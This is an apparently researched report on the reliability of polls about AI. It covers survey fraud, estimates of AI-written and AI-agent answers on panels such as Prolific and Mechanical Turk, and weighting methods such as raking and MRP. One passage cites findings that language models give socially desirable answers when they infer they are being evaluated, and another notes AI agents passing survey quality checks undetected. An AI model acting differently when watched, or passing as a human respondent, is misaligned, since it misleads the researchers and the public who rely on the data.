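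A modest number of false answers can produce a rise like the one among young people. If the true figure had stayed at 4%, about one in eight supposed 18- to 24-year-olds would have had to claim falsely that they went to church. Among all adults, false claims from about one in 23 would have been enough to turn 8% into 12%.

YouGov gives two reasons why this survey was especially vulnerable. Fraudsters pretend to belong to hard-to-recruit groups because they expect more invitations and money, and these groups have few genuine members to outnumber them. The survey also had detailed quotas for young people by ethnicity, plus an extra sample of regular churchgoers. Researchers studying attitudes to AI often look for small groups too, such as programmers who use AI agents or illustrators who have lost work to image generators, which gives fraudsters the same incentive.

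YouGov says it has since cut the share of British panel members who fail its tests to under 1%, though this counts only the fraud that the tests catch. The Bible Society, in a statement that Langer quotes, said it couldn't see YouGov's fraud systems and had to rely on assurances. People who commission polls about AI are usually in the same position.

### Ten million dollars of fabricated data

In the American case, the survey companies produced the false answers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026), staff at Op4G, a market research company in New Hampshire, decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. They paid people they called "ants" a small fee to pose as ordinary respondents and fill in surveys. Op4G and a second company, Slice, billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work between 2014 and early 2025. In the later years, false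 data generated about 90% of the two companies' revenue. Prosecutors charged eight people, three of whom had pleaded guilty by March 2026.

The companies mixed the false answers with real ones, which makes the damage hard to measure. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* describes a psychologist, David Victorson, who used Op4G for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of his data were probably genuine, but that nobody could say how much. He collected all the data again, and his main findings held, though the numbers changed slightly. A journal retracted another team's study of young adults with cancer.

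Victorson's experience is mildly reassuring about broad findings, but it is one case, and researchers whose studies failed are less likely to discuss them. The fraud lasted a decade before a whistleblower inside Op4G exposed it. Some clients were hospitals and universities, so even careful buyers were not protected.

### How common are AI-written answers?

Careless respondents can now use chatbots to answer surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that language models can affect a study. Some people use a model for part of a task, such as wording an answer, some hand the whole survey to an AI agent, and some behave differently because they suspect that others in the study are using AI.

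The current dispute began with Westwood (2025), who built an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed the usual quality checks. This showed that AI could complete surveys undetected, but not how often it does. Westwood and Frederick (2026) then looked for signs of AI use in how respondents on Prolific typed and pasted, and estimated that 4.4% were affected. According to Langer, they called this a lower bound.

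Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely failed. All of the agents with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 8.6% and 19.6%.

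Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked only for agents that complete studies with no human involved. They found that such agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In a reply to Westwood, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) questioned the evidence for "real and substantial" contamination, a phrase from the title of Westwood and Frederick's paper. Rothschild and Gordon worked on both the reply and the 1% estimate, so the two are not independent.

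Sehgal and colleagues looked at what people had typed into ChatGPT instead of using detection tests. They matched the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who worked on Prolific, by time, with 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or contributed to an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1%, and the rate didn't rise over the three years. Twenty-one people, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of these submissions.

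| Source | What the researchers counted | Where | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and Frederick | Respondents whose typing or pasting suggested AI | Prolific | 4.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five tests | Prolific | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five tests | Mechanical Turk | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | AI agents working with no human involved | Most platforms | At most 1% |
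| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study | Prolific | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT helped with an answer | Prolific | 1% |

### Why the estimates differ

The last two rows describe the same 408 people. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so someone who used ChatGPT only once in three years would still count towards the 68%. The share of submissions matters more to a pollster, because a poll collects one submission from each person.

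Detection tests also flag some genuine people. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the same share of human respondents on Prolific failed, and every AI agent did, AI agents would make up about 3.7% of the Prolific sample instead of 6%. Even this is probably too high, since people at home can look up answers or paste text, which the in-person group could hardly do. With only 200 Prolific respondents, chance alone could have moved the 6% by about three points either way, and the difference from the in-person group wasn't statistically significant.

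The kind of task matters too. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey with several written questions in the summer of 2025 and suspected that 4 of 50 Prolific respondents (8%) had used a chatbot. The number was 1 of 50 in a longer version and none when the survey asked people not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, the figure was 84%. Sehgal and colleagues studied submissions from every kind of task, including many with little to write.

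The ChatGPT histories also have weaknesses. More than three-quarters of the donors used another AI service at least monthly, and the data didn't include those chats. People who run fake accounts on a large scale would be unlikely to donate their histories. But the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use AI on surveys more than others do. The researchers used a language model to classify the submissions, and it agreed well, though not perfectly, with human judges. If it wrongly flagged even 3 in 1,000 unassisted submissions, those errors would account for nearly a third of the 1%.

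The estimates are closer than they first appear. On Prolific, AI probably affects between 1% and 4% of the answers to an ordinary survey, with the higher figures for surveys that ask for written answers. The rate is much higher on Mechanical Turk, and marketplaces such as Cint are somewhere between. Part of the remaining dispute is about how to describe the numbers. Langer points out that Zhang and colleagues call 6% on Prolific a low rate, while Westwood and Frederick consider 4.4% on the same site alarming.

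Prolific has given people little reason to stop using AI. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, almost the same share as for other submissions. Payment decisions were made on 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI, and researchers paid for all of them.

Randomly recruited panels offer cheats much less money. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents, Courtney Kennedy estimates that someone with five AI accounts on opt-in sites could in theory earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and earns about $22. Members can still consult a chatbot while answering, but nobody can join the panel to do so at scale.

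### When a chatbot supplies an opinion about AI

Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of the assisted submissions included a subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference, that came from ChatGPT. This is about 0.55% of all submissions, or five or six people in a poll of 1,000. Even if ChatGPT gave them all the same opinion, the result would move by about half a percentage point at most.

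As with professional respondents, how far these answers shift a result depends on how common they are and how much they differ from the rest. Westwood and Frederick projected that a 4.4% rate of AI-written answers could inflate a result by 2.3 points, which implies that those answers differed from the others by about 52 points. The same difference would move the result by about half a point at a rate of 1%, and by about 10 points at 20%, which is close to the highest failure rate outside Mechanical Turk.

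The direction of the shift is harder to predict. A chatbot that writes "AI needs careful oversight" may be reproducing what most people say, what its developer trained it to say, or the answer it has inferred is expected. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier work in which language models leaned towards socially desirable answers when they inferred they were being evaluated. The tendency was stronger in newer models. Kennedy says that AI stand-ins for the public stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. A poll about AI with many such answers might therefore show too much agreement on moderate regulation and too few people at either extreme.

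Real respondents who seem to use chatbots don't clearly fit this picture. In the drone privacy survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected chatbot users differed from the others on six of nine opinion questions. They were less likely to support strict rules on data, which is the less cautious position. But nobody knows whether a chatbot answered the multiple-choice questions, or whether people who paste in chatbot text for their written answers also click carelessly. On a reading question that chatbots answer easily, 67% of suspected users were correct, against 91% of the others, which suggests careless clicking.

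Polls about AI have a further problem, because people who use chatbots to answer surveys differ from the public on the subject of the poll. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Responses that failed their tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. If an AI agent produced those ratings, they are nobody's opinion and the pollster should delete them. But if they came from people who had used a chatbot and saw nothing wrong with it, they are sincere opinions, and deleting them would make the public look more disapproving than it is.

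The same applies when someone asks a chatbot whether AI development is too fast, reads the reply and agrees with it. That person now holds the opinion, much as if they had read it in a newspaper, although they may not have held it before the survey. Someone who pastes the reply without reading it has given no opinion. Chat histories aren't enough to distinguish these two cases, because they showed Sehgal and colleagues what ChatGPT wrote but not whether the person believed it.

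Researchers could estimate how much AI-written answers could distort a large poll about AI by putting its questions to the main chatbots many times, with and without a description of the person supposedly answering, and comparing the replies with those of a randomly recruited panel. If the replies were close to the panel's, AI-written answers would do little harm to the headline figures, though they would still hide disagreement. If they were 50 points apart on some questions, pollsters would know to check those results first.

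## Can demographic reweighting correct an opt-in sample?

After deleting bogus respondents, a pollster still has only the genuine people who chose to join the panel. The usual remedy, weighting, works well when the pollster knows what kinds of people the sample lacks, but AI polls often lack people for reasons the census doesn't record.

### Raking

Most public pollsters weight by raking. As Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) explain in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, the pollster picks several traits with known population totals, adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats until the weighted sample matches all the totals at once.

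Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50 and 40% have a degree. A pollster's sample of 100 people contains 40 graduates and 20 non-graduates under 50, and 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates aged 50 or over. So 60% of the sample is under 50 and 60% has a degree. The pollster first adjusts for age, multiplying the weights of people under 50 by 50/60 and everyone else's by 50/40.

| Step | Share under 50 | Share with a degree |
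|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 60% | 60% |
| Adjust for age | 50% | 58.3% |
| Adjust for education | 46.9% | 40% |
| Adjust for age again | 50% | 40.5% |
| Adjust for education again | 49.9% | 40% |

Each adjustment disturbs the previous one, but by less each time. At the end, a young graduate counts as 0.6 of a person and an older non-graduate as 1.7.

Raking is easy to use because it needs only the population total for each trait, but it keeps whatever relationship the traits have in the sample. In this sample, the odds of having a degree are twice as high for people under 50 as for older people, and raking leaves that ratio unchanged even if it is wrong for the country. To address this, Mercer and colleagues also raked on pairs of demographic traits, such as age by education.

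### Multilevel regression and poststratification

In multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), the pollster estimates opinion within narrow population groups, such as women over 60 without a degree in Ohio, instead of weighting individual respondents. Many groups will have few respondents or none, so the pollster fits a multilevel model that predicts opinion from age, education, state and other traits. If the sample has three women from the Ohio group and all three support a pause on AI, the model pulls the estimate for that group from 100% towards the answers of similar women elsewhere. The pull is stronger when the group has fewer respondents.

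Poststratification then adds the groups up in census proportions:

national estimate = sum over all groups of (group's share of adults × group's estimated support)

Suppose three groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of adults, and the model's estimates of their support for a pause are 70%, 55% and 45%. The national estimate is 14 + 16.5 + 22.5, or 53%. If the groups had made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the sample, a simple count would have given 60.5%.

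MRP can handle many more traits and combinations than raking, because no group needs its own respondents. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this as its main advantage in a blog post reproduced as *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018). But the pollster has to build a separate model for every question and know how many people have each combination of traits, not just the total for each trait. The census gives those numbers for age, sex and education but not for political party or AI use.

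### When weighting works

Raking and MRP both work only if, within each group the pollster weights, the people who took part think like the people who did not.

Suppose half the public uses AI, close to the 49% who use chatbots according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). If 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried about AI, then 50% of the public is worried. A pollster recruits an opt-in sample with the same age mix as the public, but 75% of its members use AI. The poll's estimate of the worried share is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60, or 45%. Weighting on age doesn't change this estimate, because the sample's age mix is already correct.

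Weighting can fix the error if the pollster also asked about AI use. Counting each user as two-thirds of a person and each non-user as two people makes the groups equal in size, and the result is 50%.

Weighting on AI use assumes that the sample's non-users worry as much as other non-users, and they may not. People who have joined a survey website are comfortable online, and those who don't use AI may just not have tried a chatbot yet. If only 50% of these non-users worry, the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50, which is 45% again.

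| Sample | Users worried | Non-users worried | Before weighting | After weighting on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users like those in the public | 40% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| Non-users less worried than the public's | 40% | 50% | 42.5% | 45% |
| Non-users more worried than the public's | 40% | 70% | 47.5% | 55% |

In the last row, the sample's non-users avoid AI on principle, and weighting turns a 2.5-point error into a 5-point error in the other direction. A pollster who sees only the sample can't tell which row applies.

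The Sentience Institute's comparison suggests that the condition often fails for attitudes to AI. Its Prolific and Ipsos samples still differed on most questions after both were weighted to census figures.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in any unweighted sample, random or not:

error = correlation between taking part and opinion × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

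The correlation is between taking part and holding the opinion, each coded 1 or 0 for everyone in the population. If people who hold the opinion are more likely to take part, the correlation is positive and the poll overstates how common the opinion is. In the second term, f is the fraction of the population in the sample. The standard deviation measures how divided people are. For a yes/no question, it is 0.5 when opinion splits evenly and 0.3 when it splits 90 to 10, so the error is smaller on lopsided questions, other things being equal.

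Suppose a poll reaches 2,000 of 260 million adults and asks an evenly split question. Then f is about 0.0000077, and the second term is about 361. With a correlation of just 0.0005, the error is:

0.0005 × 361 × 0.5 ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

That correlation is large for such a tiny sample. It means about nine in every million people who hold the opinion took part, compared with six in every million of those who don't. In a random sample of this size, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006 in either direction, giving an error of about one point.

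Meng also uses the correlation to calculate the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of 31 people would typically miss by 9 points, so on this question the 2,000 volunteers are only about that accurate. His own example is the 2016 presidential election, for which he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

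Interviewing more volunteers doesn't reduce the error. If the pollster recruits 8,000 people from the same website, with the same nine-to-six imbalance, the correlation doubles, the second term halves and the error stays at 9 points.

The formula also has a version for weighted samples. Good weights bring the correlation closer to zero, but uneven weights reduce the effective sample size and so increase the second term. Weighting helps when the first effect is larger. A pollster can calculate the correlation only by knowing the true answer, which nobody knows for opinions on AI. The formula shows how small a difference in willingness to take part can make a poll badly wrong, but not whether a particular poll has that difference. It also assumes that people answer truthfully.

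### Pew's test of methods and variables

The 2018 study by Mercer and colleagues at Pew tested weighting by comparing opt-in survey results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, most of them run by the government. In June and July 2016, three companies each gave the same questionnaire to more than 10,000 opt-in respondents.

The researchers tried raking and two more elaborate methods, matching and propensity weighting, separately and in combination. For matching, the technique YouGov uses, they kept only the volunteers most similar to 1,500 target records drawn from a model of the population. For propensity weighting, they estimated how likely each kind of person was to be in the opt-in sample and gave less weight to the likelier kinds. They ran every method once with basic demographics (age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region) and once with party, ideology, voter registration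 and whether people called themselves evangelical Christians added.

| Weighting | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and political traits | 6.3 |
| Best result of any method, with at least 5,500 interviews | 6.0 |

Even the best method removed only about 30% of the error. The choice of traits to weight on mattered much more than the choice of method, and no elaborate method beat raking by more than 0.3 points on average. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews did not reduce the error after raking, as Meng's formula predicts.

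The table slightly understates what demographic weighting can do, because the companies had already filled demographic quotas and the samples were roughly balanced before Pew weighted them. But most opt-in polls on AI use quotas too, so they can realistically expect a similarly small gain from weighting.

Weighting on political traits helped most on political questions, where the average error on voting and contacting officials fell from 22.3 points to 10.6 at best. Pew got smaller gains on technology, where the unweighted samples had some large errors, such as overstating tablet ownership by 20 points. Weighting made the results on personal finances worse. The volunteers were better educated than the public but also poorer, and 13 points more likely to live in a household that had received food stamps. Giving graduates less weight corrected the education mix but made the sample poorer still.

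Gelman objects that elaborate methods help because they let a pollster adjust for more traits, but Pew gave every method the same two lists of traits. Pew also didn't test multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Gelman and Pew disagree less than it seems, because both think the traits matter most.

The study's opinion questions are the best guide to how political weighting would affect AI polls. Adding political traits to the weighting reduced estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, from 51% to 46%, and approval of Obama from 56% to 52%. The share who thought the economic system favours powerful interests stayed at 72%, and the share who wanted government to do more fell by only one point. Political weighting therefore mainly changes estimates of opinions that follow party lines. Concern about AI follows party lines much less closely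 than support for the Affordable Care Act did, so political weighting would probably change estimates of it very little.

Some studies have found that weighting increases error overall. In slides published by NISS (2017), an American statistics institute, Mercer cites a comparison by Gittelman and colleagues in which weighting increased the error in 12 of 17 online samples.

### The vaccine surveys

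*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three American surveys from early 2021 with the government's count of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated, and the count gave the true figure.

| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
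| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 a wave | About 1,000 a wave |
| Recruitment | Invitations to Facebook users | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | Ipsos's randomly recruited KnowledgePanel |
| Main weighting traits | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and, in some waves, party |
| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

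The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, but that probably does not fully explain its error. Graduates were more likely to be vaccinated, and the share of people without a degree in the weighted sample was almost 20 points too low. However, the Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and its estimate was nearly as far off.

Bradley and colleagues tested the effect of weighting by reweighting one March Axios-Ipsos wave on age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey had done. The overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the same time. Poor weighting therefore explains very little of the difference between the surveys, and most of it comes from who answered.

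The researchers calculated that by April, the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly responses were equivalent to fewer than ten from a random sample. The errors also grew with time, so both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The researchers suggest this happened partly because people's own choices came to matter more than their place in the queue. Even if the same kind of people answered every week, the survey would become less accurate as their behaviour diverged from the public's. An AI tracker could drift in a similar way if survey volunteers take up each new AI tool sooner than everyone else.

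In *Big data, big problems* (2021), the designers of the Facebook survey replied that the correlation in Meng's formula can't summarise a survey's quality for every purpose, and in particular can't show whether the survey is suitable for tracking trends. They also said that the framework ignores errors other than sampling bias. This second complaint is partly right. Bradley and colleagues calculate the correlation from the total error, so it does include false answers, but it no longer isolates the effect of who took part. The designers' case on trends is weaker, because their survey got the trend in vaccination wrong.

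Both large surveys invited people at random and then depended on those who replied, so neither was an opt-in sample in the usual sense. Volunteers who find their own way to a survey website are unlikely to be easier to correct. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the researchers checked also failed to match the government count.

### Rethink Priorities' polls

The most careful attempt to correct a Prolific sample on AI is *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities. Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 American adults without quotas in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause. They advertised the study as "A survey about current attitudes" so that people couldn't choose it out of interest in AI.

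Elsey and Moss then used MRP with age, sex, race, income, education, party, state and the state's Republican vote in 2020. They took the population figures from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Because that survey has no question about party, they estimated the party mix within each group from a large academic election survey.

| Question | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Comparison poll |
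|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose | YouGov: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| Federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | 70% yes, 21% no | Monmouth University: 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| More good or more harm from AI | 48% good, 31% harm, 19% equal | Monmouth University: 9% good, 41% harm, 46% equal |

Both organisations found that supporters of the pause outnumber opponents by at least two to one. The most comparable version of YouGov's question gave both sides, and 60% were in favour. Elsey and Moss think their more neutral wording may explain why their figure was lower. Their question referred to "some" technology leaders who had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000. This is possible, although YouGov's three versions differed by only three points. A surplus of AI enthusiasts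 on Prolific would also reduce support, and the two polls can't separate these explanations. Even if the figures had matched, that wouldn't settle much, because YouGov's respondents were volunteers too.

Monmouth's polls are a better test, because at that time it interviewed random samples by telephone. The gap on good and harm is very large. The middle answer can't fully explain it, because nearly half of Monmouth's sample chose "equal" and 41% still expected more harm, 10 points above the Prolific estimate. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have frightened people. It also polled only 805 adults, and did so more than two months earlier. But the gap is in the same direction as the one Konya and colleagues found, where the Prolific sample was far keener on AI than Pew's panel.

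An optimistic sample doesn't always give answers friendlier to the AI industry. In the Rethink Priorities data, people who expected AI to do more good were less likely to want regulation, so a surplus of enthusiasts should have reduced support for an agency. Instead, support was 15 points higher than in Monmouth's poll. One possible reason is that Prolific's members tend to be more liberal than the public, and weighting on party may not correct for this if Prolific's Republicans are less conservative than other Republicans.

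Elsey and Moss worried that their respondents were online too much to be representative, so they repeated the analysis with weights that included how often people use the internet. The estimates hardly changed. They also point out that infrequent internet users were, if anything, more concerned about AI, so the poll is unlikely to exaggerate concern. That is reasonable, but the check is a weak test of the bias that matters here, because everyone on Prolific is online enough to earn money there, and frequent internet users include both people who use chatbots all day and people who never use them.

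In June 2023 Rethink Priorities used the same method on 2,407 new respondents and estimated that 59% of adults agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also repeated its question on daily worry, and the share who worried only a little or not at all was 68%, down from 72% in April. The comparison over time is more trustworthy than either figure if Prolific attracted the same kind of people in both months.

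### Which traits to weight on

Weighting on a trait corrects a poll only if the sample has the wrong mix on that trait and the groups disagree. For a trait that splits people into two groups, the size of the correction is:

correction = excess share of one group in the sample × gap in opinion between the groups

The table uses polls from two randomly recruited panels, Pew's and NORC's AmeriSpeak, and a hypothetical opt-in sample in which one group is overrepresented by 10 percentage points.

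| Trait | Question | Gap between groups | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | AI is advancing too quickly (Pew, February 2026) | At most 4 points (61% to 65% across age groups) | At most 0.4 points |
| Party | AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 22 points (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) | 2.2 points |
| Daily AI use | AI will make society better (NORC, November 2025) | About 37 points (66% of daily users, about 29% of others) | 3.7 points |

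The questions differ, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but their order is informative. Pew Research Center found almost no difference by age in views on the pace of AI. Weighting on age can therefore move that result by at most four points, however wrong a poll's age mix is.

A sample can still be biased when weighting barely changes its estimates, although this stability is often taken as reassurance. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an online survey in Italy in which 80.4% of respondents used AI chatbots, weighted its results to official population figures. The estimates for why people used AI moved by about three points at most, which the paper cites as a sign that its findings are robust. The small change shows only that the sample's demographic mix was not causing a large error. Weighting by age would also barely change the estimates from a sample of AI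 enthusiasts whose ages matched the population's.

Party is worth including in the weights. Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) reports that after demographic weighting, an online opt-in panel still differed from Pew's annual reference survey on party and volunteering, and it raises the question of whether pollsters should choose weights to suit the topic. But weighting on party can't shift an estimate about AI by 15 or 30 points. Pew's 2016 opt-in samples had 8 points too many Democrats. Even if all of the excess Democrats had replaced Republicans, AP-NORC's party gap on the pace of AI would produce an error of less than two points.

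Party targets also go out of date. Mercer and colleagues warn that a pollster who weights to an old party balance could hide a real change in opinion. AI is a difficult topic for models that use opinions from older surveys, because the gap between the parties has reversed on some questions. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center.

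Weighting on religion may also help, since Prolific's members are less religious than the Ipsos sample in the Sentience Institute's comparison. Pollsters can take a target from Pew's reference survey. The benefit would depend on how much religious and secular people of the same age, education and party disagree about AI.

AI use is the strongest candidate, but researchers have mostly used it for another purpose. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 AI users on Prolific in June 2026. It used Pew's adoption rates by age and by education to estimate a rate for each combination of the two, then weighted respondents to match the resulting profile of American AI users. This corrects the sample's age and education mix but not how heavily respondents use AI. Because the sample excludes non-users, it also can't show what the public as a whole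 thinks.

### Finding a target for AI use

Weighting on AI use requires a trustworthy figure for how many people use it, and the published figures disagree.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | June 2025 | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |
| NORC | November 2025 | Has used AI in personal life | 62% (21% daily) |
| YouGov | February 2026 | Has used AI | 63% (23% regularly) |
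| Pew | February 2026 | Uses AI chatbots | 49% (24% daily) |
| SSRS | May 2026 | Used an AI platform in the past week | 65% |

The first row comes from USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, the second from NORC (2026), the third from YouGov (2026) and the last from SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), which reports Edison Research's tracker. In February, Edison put weekly use at 52%, slightly above Pew's figure for people who use chatbots at all. Weekly users can't outnumber people who ever use AI, so the definitions must differ, probably because respondents take "AI platform" to include more products than "chatbot".

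In the example where 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried, weighting to a target of 49% users gives 50.2% worried, and a target of 65% gives 47%. A careless choice of target could therefore introduce an error of about three points. The pollster should copy the question word for word from the survey that supplies the target and use a figure from the same month, because Edison's figure rose by 13 points in three months. Daily use may be a safer target than any use, because the three figures for daily or regular use range only from 21% to 24%, and daily users have the most distinctive opinions.

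A large government survey would normally be the best source, but the Census Bureau's figure comes from its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, which asks about households, so one where only a teenager uses AI counts the same as one where everybody does. The survey also replaced the Household Pulse, which overstated vaccination by 14 points. Stepler (2026), in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, warns that the new survey's results are subject to sampling, non-sampling and modelling errors.

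The Current Population Survey, the government's main survey of employment, would be a better benchmark. NTIA's *2025 Internet Use Survey Information Collection* (2025), from the federal telecommunications agency, proposed adding 61 questions on internet use to the survey's November 2025 edition. The notice covers broadband and doesn't mention AI. An annual question about how often each person uses a chatbot would give pollsters a much firmer target than they have now.

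### Calibrating to a probability panel

A pollster can also create its own weighting target by putting the same questions to a small randomly recruited sample and a large opt-in sample at the same time. It weights the volunteers to match the random sample on traits that the census doesn't measure, then combines the two samples. SSRS, an American research company that sells this service, says that volunteers differ from the public in their media habits, shopping, life satisfaction, altruism and civic life as well as their demographics. For an AI poll, the weighting traits should include how often people use chatbots and how much they trust technology companies.

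This solves the problem of mismatched questions and dates, but volunteers who never use AI may still differ from randomly recruited people who never use it. The pollster can check this by comparing how worried the two groups are about AI. If they are equally worried, weighting on AI use is probably safe. Otherwise, the pollster will know not to rely on the volunteers for that question.

Pollsters can even weight on the opinion itself. From June 2021, AP-NORC weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination count, according to Bradley and colleagues, which made the vaccination figure correct by design. This helped with other questions to the extent that they were related to vaccination. A pollster could similarly weight volunteers so that 63% of them say AI is advancing too quickly, as on Pew's panel, and then ask about detailed policies that Pew hasn't covered. But the results would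 carry over any error in Pew's panel, including any surplus of AI users that Pew's weights don't correct.

### The loss of precision

The usual formula for how much precision uneven weights cost is:

effective sample size = number of respondents ÷ (1 + variance of the weights, when the weights average 1)

In the example with 75% AI users, users have a weight of two-thirds and non-users a weight of 2. The variance of the weights is 0.75 × (1/3)² + 0.25 × 1², or one-third, so the 2,000 respondents give an effective sample of 1,500. If random error were the only problem, the margin of error would rise from 2.2 points to 2.5, a small increase compared with the five-point bias that weighting removes. In Pew's 2018 study, raking on demographics and political traits raised the average margin from 1.3 points to 1.9, so it roughly halved the effective sample. *Platform Choice* kept an effective sample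 of about 1,800 out of 1,999 because its weights varied less.

Reweighting by AI use makes estimates much less precise when non-users are scarce. In the experiment on AI-mediated shopping conversations, only 4.5% of participants never used an AI assistant, while 38% of NORC's respondents had never used AI in their personal lives. In a sample of 1,000 with the experiment's mix, 45 people would have to represent 38% of the country, each counting more than eight times. The effective sample would be about 280 and the margin of error about 6 points. If five of those 45 changed their answer from "worried" to "not worried", the national estimate of worry would fall by about four points.

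A quota on AI use avoids this loss, because the pollster recruits enough non-users at the start and can then give everyone a similar weight. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* similarly recommends that future work use a sample that matches the public's familiarity with generative AI. But the pollster would fill the quota with more non-users from the same website. If they worry less than other non-users, recruiting 500 of them will make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.
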